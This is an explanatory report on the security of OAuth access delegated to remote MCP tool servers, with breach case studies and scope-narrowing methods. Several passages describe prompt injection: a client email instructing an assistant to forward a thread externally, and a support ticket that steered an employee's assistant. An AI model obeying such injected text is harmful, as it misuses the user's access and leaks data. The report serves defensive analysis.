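# Broad SaaS access granted to remote AI tool servers: how the trust boundary moves and how permissions can be narrowed

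## SaaS accounts, delegated access and remote tool servers

Software as a service (SaaS) is software that a company, the SaaS provider, runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. The provider also holds its customers' data, such as mail, files, code or customer records. AI assistants can now work inside customers' SaaS accounts. An assistant is the application a user talks to, together with the language model inside it. It reaches the accounts through tool servers, programs that offer it actions such as searching a mailbox or editing a record. Most tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A tool server is remote when it runs on someone else's machine and the assistant reaches it over the internet.

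A remote tool server needs permission to act on the user's account. The user often grants that permission once, and it stays in force afterwards. It usually covers far more than any single request requires.

Use of these servers has grown quickly. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. Downloads overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the internet for running servers and confirmed 7,973 live remote ones.

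### The Acme example

Suppose an account manager asks her AI assistant to summarise her email thread with a client, Acme, and add a note to Acme's customer record. The task requires reading 12 messages and writing one note. The assistant works through a remote tool server, which she has allowed to read and delete any of the 30,000 messages in her mailbox, send email from her account, and edit any of her company's 5,000 customer records.

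The task involves one message in 2,500 and one record in 5,000. It requires no sending or deleting, and adding a note requires much less access than editing a record. The extra access normally does no harm, because the server does only what she asked. But it can cause harm if someone steals the server's credentials, if the company running the server is careless or dishonest, or if the model makes a mistake or is tricked.

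### How OAuth lets an application act on an account

Applications that needed access to a user's account used to ask for the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the internet standard that most services now follow, lists the problems with this. The application has to store the password, typically in readable form. It gets overly broad access, and the user cannot limit what it reaches or for how long. She cannot revoke one application's access without changing the password, which revokes access for all of them. A break-in at any one application exposes the password and all the data it protects.

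OAuth replaces the password with a token, a string that stands for a limited permission. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to print photos she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She is the resource owner, the person entitled to grant access. The printing service is the client, the application that requests access on her behalf. The photo site is the resource server, which holds the data and answers requests for it. The authorization server checks who she is, asks what she agrees to and issues the token. One company may run both servers, or two companies may run one each.

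In the usual flow, the application sends the user's browser to the authorization server. She logs in there and sees a consent screen that names the application and the permissions it is requesting. If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the application with a short code, which the application exchanges for an access token in a direct request to the server. Her password goes only to the authorization server, and the token never passes through her browser.

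A program on a user's machine cannot reliably keep a secret of its own, so MCP also requires desktop assistants to generate a one-time value for each login. The assistant first sends only a scrambled form of the value, then sends the original when it redeems the authorization code, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot use it.

The application attaches the access token to each request it makes to the resource server, which checks the token before serving the request. The token carries or points to a record of what the user granted and for how long. A companion standard also titled *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives a sample token that expires after 3,600 seconds. The same sample reply also contains a refresh token, a credential that the application sends only to the authorization server to get new access tokens without asking the user again. The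 new tokens may have the same scope as the old one or a narrower one. Even if each access token lasts only an hour, the application can therefore keep renewing its access until the refresh token expires or someone revokes it.

A scope is a named permission attached to a token, such as "files:read". Each authorization server defines its own scope names, and there is no central registry. Jones and Hardt intended the names for programs, not for display to users, so the authorization server describes them in its own plain words on the consent screen. Scopes can be narrow. One of the two examples in the standard limits a token to a single television channel and to certain age ratings. The scopes in the Acme example are broad. The account manager agreed to reading mail, sending mail, deleting mail and editing customer records, and none of those permissions was limited to Acme.

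Most of these access tokens are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that "any party in possession of the token" can use in any way that any other holder can. The resource server does not ask the holder to prove possession of a cryptographic key, so a copied token works as well as the original. The bearer token standard therefore requires an encrypted connection and discourages putting tokens in web addresses, which servers often log; MCP forbids the practice. Requests that an attacker makes with a stolen token appear legitimate to the resource server, according to the security part of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification.

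### What happens in one tool call

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) splits the user's side of the system into a host, which is the application, and clients, which are the parts of the host that each talk to exactly one server. The user knows the host, clients and model together as the assistant. The server is a program that publishes a list of tools and runs them on request.

A call begins with the assistant asking the server for its list. For every tool the server returns a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool expects. The assistant shows this list to the model along with the user's request. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the assistant sends the result to the server as a short structured message. For the note in the Acme example, with an invented tool name, the core of it might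 look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "add_note",
    "arguments": {
      "customer": "Acme",
      "text": "Client asked for revised delivery dates."
    }
  }
}
```

An operation is one such call with its arguments. The tool server carries it out by making its own request to the SaaS provider, usually with a different token from the one the assistant presented, and sends back a result. The assistant passes the result to the model, which either answers the user or chooses another call. Summarising the thread and adding the note would take at least two calls, one to fetch the messages and one to write the note.

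The model decides which tool to call and with what arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. It also recommends that the assistant show users the inputs before sending them, so that they can spot accidental or deliberate data leaks. Both recommendations use "should" rather than the "must" of the specification's binding rules, so an assistant that runs calls without asking can still conform to the protocol.

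In OAuth terms, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes the assistant the client and the tool server the resource server. The authorization server may be a separate party. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts the protocol, the authorization server establishes who the user is and what access she granted, while the tool server checks the token, enforces its scopes and applies any rules of its own. The assistant must send its token with every request, so the tool server can check each one.

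MCP also keeps the full conversation history with the host, and a tool server should not have access to the rest of the chat or to what other servers are doing. The account is still exposed, because the 12 Acme messages pass through the tool server in readable form on their way to the assistant, and the server could use the same permission to fetch the other 29,988 whether or not the model requests them.

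### Local and remote servers, and who runs them

A local tool server runs on the user's machine. The assistant starts it as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. The server takes its credentials from its environment, such as a key the user has saved in her settings, rather than through MCP's OAuth rules, which are not meant for this setup. Running a server locally removes the outside operator but does not narrow the permission. A local program with a token for the whole mailbox can still delete everything in it.

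A remote server waits for requests at a web address. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a local server typically serves one client and a remote server many. A remote server with a thousand users may therefore hold access to a thousand accounts in one place, and anyone on the internet can at least knock at its address. Zhou and colleagues checked what the 7,973 servers they found asked for at that point:

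| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth login | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key (a long-lived password for programs) | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The open servers in the first row are probably less of a risk than they appear, since most of those the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. The OAuth row matters most for SaaS accounts, because fixed keys provide no standard way for many users to log in, give consent and link their own accounts.

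Who operates the remote server matters as much as where it runs. Some SaaS providers run one for their own service. Google Cloud's *MCP server overview* describes such servers running on the service's own infrastructure. A user who connects to one gives her data to no new company on the server side, since the provider already holds it. Whoever runs the assistant's model still receives whatever the tools return. A third-party server belongs to another company, which obtains its own token from the SaaS provider, stores it, and handles every message or record it fetches.

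It is uncertain how common the third-party arrangement is. Zhou and colleagues closely examined 119 OAuth servers and found that 81 of them (68%) used user-delegated access to pass requests on to an external platform or another remote service. But they kept only servers that let new assistants register automatically and dropped 316 that sat behind strict company access controls, so the share could be quite different among servers that large businesses use. The count also does not separate servers by operator.

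Users may not notice who runs a remote tool server. According to Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* documentation, any MCP server that a person adds to Claude, the company's assistant, appears to that person as a "connector". The label is the same whether the SaaS provider or a stranger runs the server.

### Trust boundaries, least privilege and borrowed authority

A trust boundary encloses the parties that must behave well for a system to be secure. When the account manager reads her mail in a browser, these are mainly the mail provider and the makers of her computer and browser. An assistant adds its developer and whoever runs its model. A third-party remote server adds another company, with its staff, hosting and log files, none of which she can inspect.

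Least privilege is a rule for deciding how much power each party inside the trust boundary should have. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit. For the Acme task, the least set is reading 12 messages and adding one note.

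A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority to do something they lack the authority to do themselves. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write files in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing data.

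Hardy traced the loss to a compiler that had authority from two sources, its own directory permission and the permission of whoever ran it, and could not specify which one to use for a given file. No part of the system had malfunctioned. A remote tool server is in a similar position because it has access to many people's accounts and acts on outside requests. If it fails to match a request with the right person's access, it can serve the wrong person.

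Prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model reads so that the model follows them. It works because the user's request and the retrieved content reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell which parts carry the user's authority. Anyone who can email the account manager can therefore put text in front of her assistant. If one of the 12 Acme messages tells the assistant to forward the thread to an outside address and the model complies, the assistant sends an ordinary tool call with a valid token. The tool server has permission to send mail, so it forwards the thread without the attacker having to steal a credential. The call would have failed if she had granted only read access and permission to add notes.

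## Who must be trusted once a remote server holds the access

The forwarded Acme thread involved no stolen credential or dishonest company. But once the account manager connects a third-party tool server, she also depends on the honesty and competence of several parties she never chose. Some can use her access themselves, and others can influence how the assistant uses it.

### The parties before and after the connection

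Connecting an assistant through an outside company's tool server adds four parties to those she already relied on, and gives two others a new part to play:

| Party | Before she connects | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SaaS provider | Holds her data and checks her login | Also answers requests that carry the tool server's token |
| Operator of the tool server | No role | Runs the code that acts on her account, and sees every message it fetches |
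| Operator's staff | No role | Anyone who can reach the stored tokens can copy her access |
| Operator's suppliers | No role | Hosting companies and authors of software components can expose the tokens or change what the server does |
| Developer of the assistant | No role | Receives what the tools return, and controls the software that sends the calls |
| Anyone whose text the model reads | Can try to mislead her | Can also try to mislead the model, which acts with her permission |

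A SaaS provider that runs the tool server itself still has an extra program to secure, and that program may hold the access of every customer who uses it.

The operator has to be honest as well as careful. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* describes postmark-mcp, a tool server for email with about 1,500 downloads a week. In version 1.0.16, its developer added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email, including password resets, invoices and internal memos, to an outside domain. People who ran this server themselves still had to trust its author. The operator of a remote server could make the same change without users installing an update.

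A remote server must also store the upstream tokens it presents to SaaS providers, usually along with refresh tokens. Encrypting this store protects the tokens if a disk or backup is stolen. It does much less against someone who controls the running server, because the server has to decrypt a token before using it. Malware on the laptop of one engineer with the right access can therefore be enough to expose the tokens.

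Most operators rent their computers and build on other people's software. Ferry's *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise* describes a configuration flaw at a company that hosts MCP servers for others. Until the company fixed it, the flaw opened a way into more than 3,000 hosted servers and put their customers' API keys at risk. An operator on that service could have exposed its users without making any mistake of its own.

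The assistant is a point of failure separate from the tool server. *ChatGPT-Sicherheitslücke* (Ladner, September 2026) reported that researchers at the security company Check Point had found a hidden channel in ChatGPT through which an attacker could read a user's mailbox. A well-run tool server offers little protection against such a flaw, because the server is supposed to give the assistant the mail it requests.

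Someone who holds no access token can sometimes direct how one is used by writing text that an AI assistant reads. Willison (2025) summarised a demonstration of this against Atlassian's tool server. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing instructions, and an employee's assistant followed them with the employee's privileges.

SaaS providers do not necessarily accept responsibility for judging all these parties. Atlassian tells customers that using MCP clients with its products is "a customer-elected action" and advises them on precautions to consider first.

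### Why the SaaS provider accepts a thief's calls

A copied token works as well as the original because it passes the same checks that it is genuine, has not expired and covers the request. The SaaS provider might notice an unfamiliar network address or a sudden rise in the number of calls. But applications routinely call from data centres, at any hour and in bulk, so a thief's calls stand out less than a strange login to a person's account would.

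Whoever steals a token skips both the password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone (David, 2026, *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*). Those checks happen before the token is issued. *Mittwald gehackt*, from the web host Cyberdine Systems, describes a token as a login that has already taken place.

Changing the password may not help either. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that OAuth tokens survive password changes, and that companies rarely audit an application once it is authorised. To shut the thief out, someone has to notice the theft, and then either the user has to withdraw the application's permission or the provider or operator has to revoke the tokens. Google Workspace keeps its OAuth logs for six months by default on many plans, so an investigation that starts later may find no trace of how the thief got in.

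### How one employee's consent can expose a company

Under OAuth, the logged-in user decides whether to grant access. At work, much of what that user's account can access belongs to the employer. An account manager, for example, may be able to edit all 5,000 customer records because her job requires it, and when she approves the tool server, she gives that access to an outside company. Nobody else has to agree unless an administrator has restricted such approvals.

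A company's usual supplier checks may never cover an application that an employee signs up for on her own, because the company reviews the firms it has contracts with. Forrester, in *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, blames the April 2026 breach at the hosting company Vercel on such a "definition gap". Trend Micro recommends treating every authorised OAuth application as a supplier with lasting access to company data, which means reviewing it, monitoring it and periodically asking for fresh approval.

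A company can't rely on each employee being fairly careful, because small individual risks add up across a workforce. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 500 employees, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of approving an application that a thief later breaks into. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one such approval that year is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

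Administrators can make the decision for employees if the SaaS provider gives them the controls. Some providers reserve these controls for their largest customers. Asana, which sells project management software, lets only customers on its Enterprise+ and Legacy Enterprise plans allow or block particular MCP clients through its app management.

### Excess authority in the Acme example

Excess authority is the set of actions that a token permits but the task does not require. If P is the set of permitted actions and T is the set of required actions, the excess is P \ T.

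The simplest way to count it is to pair each kind of action with each item it can affect:

| Action | Token permits | Task needs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message | 30,000 messages | 12 messages | 29,988 messages |
| Delete a message | 30,000 messages | None | 30,000 messages |
| Edit a customer record | 5,000 records | One added note | 4,999 records, and every other change to Acme's |
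| Send an email | Any text to any address | None | All of it |

Excluding email, the token permits 65,000 pairs of action and item, and the task uses 13 of them, or one in 5,000. Withdrawing the permission to delete would remove 30,000 pairs without affecting the account manager's work on this task.

The count doesn't measure harm well, because it weights every pair equally. Most of the 29,988 unneeded messages are probably dull, but one may contain a password reset link for another service. Permission to send has no finite count, and it may be the most dangerous item in the table, since a thief could write to clients in her name. The numbers are more useful for comparing two versions of the same permission, such as reading the whole mailbox and reading one folder, than for adding up different permissions.

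The tool server also keeps its access for longer than it needs. If a task takes two minutes and the permission lasts 90 days, the server has access for about 65,000 times as long as the task requires.

Least privilege limits how much a dishonest operator can take, but the user still has to choose an honest one, because removing all the excess would still leave T. The 12 Acme messages may contain prices or contract terms, which an operator with access to only those messages could still sell. The postmark-mcp developer likewise needed little beyond what the server's job required, since a program that sends email can add a recipient.

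Chainstack, which runs blockchain infrastructure, had a breach involving an MCP server in its development environment. According to EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026), the server required no login and had administrator rights over a whole cluster of machines. The intruder later used stolen machine identities to enter parts of production and query a customer database. Nobody had delegated a SaaS account in this case, but the server, much like the one in the Acme example, could do far more than its users needed, and here anyone who reached it could use those rights.

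### How exposure grows with users, scope and time

Excess authority describes one token and one task, whereas exposure is what a thief could reach by copying everything the tool server stores. A first estimate of exposure is the number of users times the number of items each token reaches times how long the tokens stay usable after the theft.

If 1,000 people with mailboxes like the account manager's connect to one server, a single break-in exposes 30 million messages. A thief would otherwise have to break into 1,000 separate accounts, so a popular server is a much more attractive target than any one of its users. Even a cautious user has no control over how many strangers' tokens are stored in the same database as hers.

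If those 1,000 people are instead colleagues who all use the same 5,000 customer records, the thief gets 5,000 records, not five million, because the first token already reaches all of them. The exposure of a company's shared files and records therefore depends mainly on whether anyone has connected, and persuading half the staff to disconnect may barely reduce it.

Token lifetime also matters less simply than the multiplication suggests. Asana issues access tokens for its MCP server that expire after one hour, along with refresh tokens. A thief who takes only the access token has at most an hour. One who takes a working refresh token may have until somebody revokes it, and 30 days would be 720 times as long. (An application often has to present a secret of its own to renew a token, but a thief inside the operator's systems may well find that too.)

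Yet an hour can be long enough for a program to copy all 30,000 messages, which would take 50 minutes at ten messages a second. A short lifetime protects mail that has not arrived yet and limits how long the thief can send, edit or delete. It does little for messages already in the mailbox. Only a narrower scope or a limit on the rate of requests would protect those.

### Tokens stolen from an outside company: Vercel and Salesloft Drift

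The April 2026 breach of Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other companies, began at Context.ai, a small firm whose AI Office Suite had agents that produced presentations, documents and spreadsheets and could act in users' other applications. The breach is good evidence about remote tool servers because Context.ai, like the operator of such a server, was an outside company that stored people's tokens and used them to act on their accounts. Its product was an OAuth application, though, and nobody has shown that it was an MCP server.

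The companies' own statements and Trend Micro's reconstruction give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai releases the AI Office Suite |
| February 2026 | Credential-stealing malware infects a Context.ai employee's computer |
| March 2026 | An attacker enters Context.ai's cloud systems and takes users' OAuth tokens; the company detects the intrusion but misses the token theft |
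| March to April 2026 | The attacker uses one token to get into a Vercel employee's Google account, and moves from there into Vercel's systems |
| 19 April 2026 | Vercel and Context.ai disclose the breach |
| 16 October 2026 | Vercel finishes its repairs and closes the incident |

The February entry is the least certain. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that Hudson Rock, the security firm that had found the employee's stolen credentials, raised it only as a possible cause. Context.ai does not mention malware in its statement.

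Context.ai said in its *Security Update* (2026) that Vercel was not a customer, but that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let that grant take effect in the company's Google Workspace. The Hacker News also reported that Context.ai's browser extension included another grant, which allowed it to read a user's Google Drive files.

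Once inside, the attacker read environment variables, the settings that a customer's program loads when it runs. These often include passwords and keys for databases, payment services and other systems. Vercel (2026) said that the attacker decrypted variables that customers had not marked as sensitive, and that a "limited subset" of customers had lost credentials this way. It later found a few more affected accounts. *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise*, by the security company Wiz, calls the incident a double supply-chain attack because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach its customers. Those customers had no dealings with Context.ai and could not have known that they depended on it.

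Vercel has not published a count of affected customers, but it said that the compromise of Context.ai's Google application potentially affected hundreds of users across many organisations. Trend Micro estimates that a Vercel project commonly contains 10 to 30 environment variables, so a company with 50 projects might store 500 to 1,500 credentials there. This is an estimate of how many credentials one break-in could expose, not how many this attacker took.

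At least one credential may have been exposed nine days before the disclosure to customers. A Vercel customer said OpenAI warned him on 10 April about an exposed key that he said had never existed outside Vercel. Trend Micro treats this as a single unconfirmed report, not as evidence that Vercel already knew.

A Google Workspace setting could have stopped the chain of events at sign-up. It lets administrators block every outside application they have not reviewed, so the decision is no longer left to employees. Averlon sells security products, but its claim that this change alone would have prevented the original authorisation follows from how the setting works. An administrator might still have approved the application, but would have had the chance to limit what it could reach.

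It is harder to say whether narrower permissions would have been enough, because Vercel has not explained how the attacker got from the employee's Google account into its systems. If the attacker found a password or link in the employee's mail, an application without mail access could not have exposed it. If the attacker used the Google account to log in to other services, narrower permissions might have helped less.

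Revoking tokens in March might also have helped. Context.ai shut down the cloud environment the attacker had entered, but Google decides whether a Google token is valid, so closing the servers did not by itself disable the stolen copies. An operator that discovers an intruder near its token store can assume every token was stolen and revoke them all at once, even if its users then have to log in again. Trend Micro dates the attacker's first use of the Vercel employee's token to March as well, so revocation may have come too late to keep the attacker out of the Google account, but it could still have ended access through that token sooner.

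Vercel's default made the damage worse because customers had to mark each secret as sensitive, and many people leave such settings alone. The Hacker News reported that Vercel then decided to make "sensitive" the default for new variables.

Attackers had already used this method in August 2025, when they stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft Drift, a sales-chat service that its customers had connected to their other business software. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI, told IT Brief New Zealand that the thieves used trusted connections in that case too. A SaaS provider that accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own network addresses would have refused them from a thief's computer.

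### Access exposed by the provider's own server: Mittwald and Asana

Mittwald, a German web host, ran its own MCP server so that customers could manage their hosting through an AI assistant. Connecting to it did not require trusting a third-party operator, but an attacker used a flaw in the server to read customers' session tokens, the credentials that keep users logged in. Unlike an OAuth token with a narrow scope, each session token gave access to Mittwald's control panel with all of the customer's rights.

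David reconstructs the attack from Mittwald's report. The attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October 2026. From 23 October they behaved like an ordinary customer, opening test accounts and trying simple attacks. On 27 October they registered another account and exploited the flaw five minutes later. Eight days later, on 4 November, Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour and switched off the MCP server. The next day the company blocked customer logins to the control panel and brought in outside investigators.

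Mittwald counted 56 compromised customer projects. A single token could open several projects, because it gave access to every project its owner could reach. An agency's token might therefore expose the websites of clients who had never used an AI assistant. According to Cyberdine Systems, investigators found traces of access to files, databases or mailboxes in some of the projects. Mittwald revoked all the tokens and found no sign that anyone had published customer data.

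The cause is still unclear. Martin (2026) reported in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* that the flaw might lie in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries it used. If the flaw is in a library, other servers might share it. Mittwald promised a detailed report for the week of 9 November. It had not appeared by 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Mittwald*.

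By then Mittwald was dealing with a second attack, in which attackers had exploited a flaw in its public website during the night before 12 November. The company again shut off its control panel and remote logins as a precaution. It restored them the next day and said it had found no access to internal systems. This attack did not come through the MCP server, which was already offline, so it is not further evidence against connecting assistants.

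Mittwald's managing director believes the October attacker used AI tools, because only seconds passed between some steps. Ordinary scripts are also fast, and Martin notes that the company offered no other evidence. The attacker had eight days to use the tokens, which was ample time with or without AI tools.

Cornelißen suggests checking whether a service can restrict a token to single projects or to read-only access. At Mittwald, a token limited to one project would have kept a thief out of the projects of an agency's other clients, and a read-only token would have kept the thief from changing anything. Shorter token lifetimes would probably have helped less. Mittwald told everyone who had used the server after 27 October to assume a compromise, which suggests that new tokens remained at risk while the flaw was open. Expiry would mainly have protected customers who had connected once and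 then stopped.

Asana had an earlier failure of this kind, which it told customers "was not a result of a hack or malicious activity on our systems" (UpGuard, 2025). It released its MCP server on 1 May 2025 and on 4 June found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to MCP users in another. Asana told potentially affected customers on 16 June and had no indication that anyone had viewed another organisation's data.

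Nudge Security reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected, and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. Lyons reported in The Register that the server was offline until 17 June and that Asana did not explain the coding error.

During those 34 days, a customer could have been exposed even if it had protected every password and token perfectly. The missing control is usually called tenant isolation. For every request, the server checks which organisation the user belongs to and refuses data from any other. This check must run in the provider's code, which customers cannot inspect. A customer could have limited the damage only by granting less access, and that may not be possible. According to Asana's current documentation, MCP applications do not require specific scopes.

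### What a model adds to an old risk

SaaS integrations carried these risks long before assistants used them. Companies have connected calendars, sales tools and chat services through OAuth for years, and a stolen token gives a thief the same access whether or not the product contains a language model. Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, made this argument about Vercel in comments published by The Hacker News, saying that "none of this required a novel AI attack technique." Attackers compromise a small supplier, take the tokens it holds for customers and use them to enter those customers' systems.

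The cases here support that view. In the Context.ai and Drift cases, thieves stole stored tokens. Mittwald had a flaw in a program that handled logins, and Asana made a mistake that any service with many customers could make. None of the damage depended on a model being deceived or choosing the wrong tool, so the cases are strong evidence about how companies store and grant access but almost no evidence about how models behave.

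Blasco nevertheless thinks that AI agents make the old problem worse by increasing its scale, because agent platforms collect many broad OAuth grants and often belong to young companies without mature security programmes. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* similarly blames the spread of SaaS in general, arguing that organisations now run "an ecosystem of delegated trust" instead of a network with a clear edge.

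A model also limits what anyone can know at the moment of consent. The programmer of a conventional integration decides in advance which requests it will make. A tool that copies meetings from one calendar to another needs to read the first and write to the second, and both the user and the provider can compare those needs with the scopes it requests. An assistant gets its task later, in ordinary language. When the account manager grants P, nobody knows what she will ask the assistant to do, so T is unknown and the easy solution is to request every scope.

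The same uncertainty makes misuse harder to spot. If a calendar tool that makes the same six requests every hour downloads a mailbox, an alert can catch it. But an assistant might search old mail one day and edit 40 records the next because its user asked it to. A provider that sees only the calls cannot easily tell whether a change in activity comes from the user's instructions or from someone who has stolen the access.

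The biggest difference from a conventional integration is that anyone who emails the company has some chance of influencing an assistant's next call, for the reasons given in the previous section. Someone who emails a company with a conventional calendar integration cannot influence which requests it makes unless its programmers left a flaw, which they can fix once they find it. The routes for influence also multiply as more services are connected. An assistant with five services has 20 ordered pairs in which text from one could lead to an action in another, whereas a conventional integration typically joins two services for one purpose.

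Unlike a background integration, an assistant can stop and ask the user. Before sending the Acme thread to an unfamiliar address, for example, it can show the account manager the address and wait for her answer. This protects her if someone has misled the model, provided she reads the question. It does not protect her from a thief who has copied the upstream token, because the thief calls the SaaS provider directly, without going through the assistant.

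## Why granted scopes are broad and how to narrow them

A token's scopes determine what a thief could do with a stolen copy and what a misled model could do with the token. Narrower scopes would reduce both risks, but the user has little control over them. The SaaS provider decides which scopes exist, the tool server's operator decides which ones to advertise, and the assistant's developer decides how the assistant chooses among them. The user then sees a list, which she can often accept or refuse only as a whole.

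### What one scope covers at Google, GitHub and Slack

Google, the code-hosting company GitHub and the workplace chat company Slack each run a remote tool server for their own products and publish the scopes it uses. Even a small task tends to need a scope that covers a whole class of action:

| Task | Scope | What else the scope permits |
|---|---|---|
| Read one email thread | `gmail.readonly` | Reading all other mail and the mail settings |
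| Save one draft email | `gmail.compose` | Managing every draft and sending email |
| Read one GitHub issue (a page for discussing a bug or task) | `repo` | Changing code and managing collaborators in the user's repositories |
| Read one thread in a private Slack channel | `groups:history` | Reading the user's other private channels |
| Post one Slack message | `chat:write` | Posting in the user's other conversations |

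Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* lists four scopes for developers to add: `gmail.readonly`, `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` and `gmail.settings.basic`. Only the tool that creates mail filters needs the last one. According to Google's catalogue of Gmail scopes, `gmail.modify` permits reading, composing and sending mail, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the bin. Approving `gmail.readonly` alongside the other three therefore doesn't limit the server to reading mail.

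Google classifies all four scopes as restricted, so an application that requests them needs extra verification, plus a security assessment if it stores or transmits the data on servers. Those checks may keep out careless companies, but they don't reduce what an approved company's token can do.

Some users gave Google's Gmail MCP server permission to send mail before it had a tool for sending it. In June 2026 Google's *MCP Reference* listed ten Gmail tools, none of which sent mail. In August Google's set-up guide still listed only two scopes, `gmail.readonly` and `gmail.compose`, but `gmail.compose` allows sending as well as drafting. By December the server had 30 tools, including ones to send, reply and forward. Judging a connection by its current tools can therefore understate what the user has granted.

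In September, Google's Gmail drafting tool accepted three scopes, all of which also permitted sending. By December, Google's *MCP Tools Reference* had added `gmail.drafts` and `gmail.drafts.create`, whose names suggest they permit only drafting. But the set-up guide still listed `gmail.compose`, so a developer who copied its list would also request permission to send.

GitHub's `repo` scope is broader still. GitHub (2026) lists it in the server's guide as the scope required for both reading and writing issues. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes it as full access to public and private repositories, and it also covers some resources of the user's organisation, such as projects and team memberships. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that OAuth apps cannot get read-only access to source code.

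Some of GitHub's other scopes are narrower. A tool can list security alerts without access to the code, and reading a project board needs only `read:project`, so OAuth evidently does not require GitHub to combine reading and writing. GitHub advises developers to consider a newer type of integration, the GitHub App, which replaces scopes with more detailed permissions.

Slack has separate read scopes for public channels, private channels, group direct messages and one-to-one direct messages. A user could let an assistant read channels without giving it access to her direct messages, but she could not use these scopes to limit it to a single channel.

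Providers define scopes for classes of items instead of individual ones because a scope for every channel or repository would produce thousands of names and a consent screen that nobody would read. Broad classes also caused less trouble with conventional integrations, whose tasks were known in advance.

Users rarely narrow a broad request at the consent screen. GitHub says users can grant fewer scopes than an application requests and edit them later, but that the granted scopes will normally match the request. The Vercel employee who chose "Allow All" for Context.ai did what most people probably do. The screen lists capabilities such as reading mail, while the user is thinking about a task, and refusing often means they can't use the tool at all.

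A scope does not add to the user's rights. A GitHub token with the scope to administer an organisation cannot do so if its user is not an owner there. The same scope is therefore much more dangerous when a senior administrator grants it than when a new employee does.

### How an assistant obtains its scopes, step by step

The MCP rules of 28 July 2026 let a tool server request permissions gradually. Suppose the server in the Acme example uses five invented scopes: `mail:read`, `mail:send`, `mail:delete`, `notes:add` and `records:edit`.

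The assistant first contacts the server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401, which means that the caller must authorise first, and should name the scope it needs:

```http
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer scope="mail:read"
```

This reply is the scope challenge. (The example omits the address of a metadata document, where the server identifies its authorization server and can list scopes in a field called `scopes_supported`.) The assistant must treat the scopes in the challenge as the ones the current operation requires, so it requests only `mail:read`. The account manager approves that permission, and the assistant fetches the 12 messages.

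The model then calls the tool that adds a note. The token is valid but does not cover the call, so the server should reply with status code 403:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="notes:add"
```

The server should list every scope the operation needs in one reply, since requesting them one at a time would send the user through several consent screens for one action. It may work out the list from the call's arguments. For example, a note with an attachment might also need a file scope.

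The assistant now begins step-up authorization, asking for a further scope only when an operation first needs it. It combines the scopes it requested before with those in the new challenge, giving `mail:read` and `notes:add`, and sends the account manager back to the authorization server. If she approves, it receives a new token and retries the call. It must stop after a few failed attempts, so that a misconfigured server cannot keep sending her to consent screens.

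The server must recognise when a broad scope includes a narrow one. If a user has already granted `records:edit` and that scope includes adding notes, the server should accept a call to add a note without prompting the user again.

In the Acme example, step-up reduces the permission from 65,000 pairs of action and item, plus unlimited sending, to 35,000 pairs. The new token allows the assistant to read 30,000 messages and add a note to any of 5,000 records, and the task uses 13 of these pairs. The assistant can no longer send, delete or edit, which removes some of the worst possible damage. It can still read the entire mailbox, because these scopes separate kinds of action but not individual messages.

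These measures limit only the server token, which the assistant presents to the tool server. A third-party operator also holds an upstream token for the mail or customer records, and narrowing the server token does not automatically narrow the upstream token's scopes. Step-up can therefore stop a misled assistant from sending mail, but an attacker who breaks into the operator's systems could still find an upstream token that permits it. The user is protected against both only if the operator also keeps the upstream scopes narrow.

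GitHub (2026) announced in January that its remote server uses step-up for people who log in through OAuth, issuing scope challenges as needed. Glama's *PAT Scope Filtering*, a copy of GitHub's instructions, gives the example of creating an issue. The server returns a challenge, the assistant prompts for the missing scope, and the call then completes.

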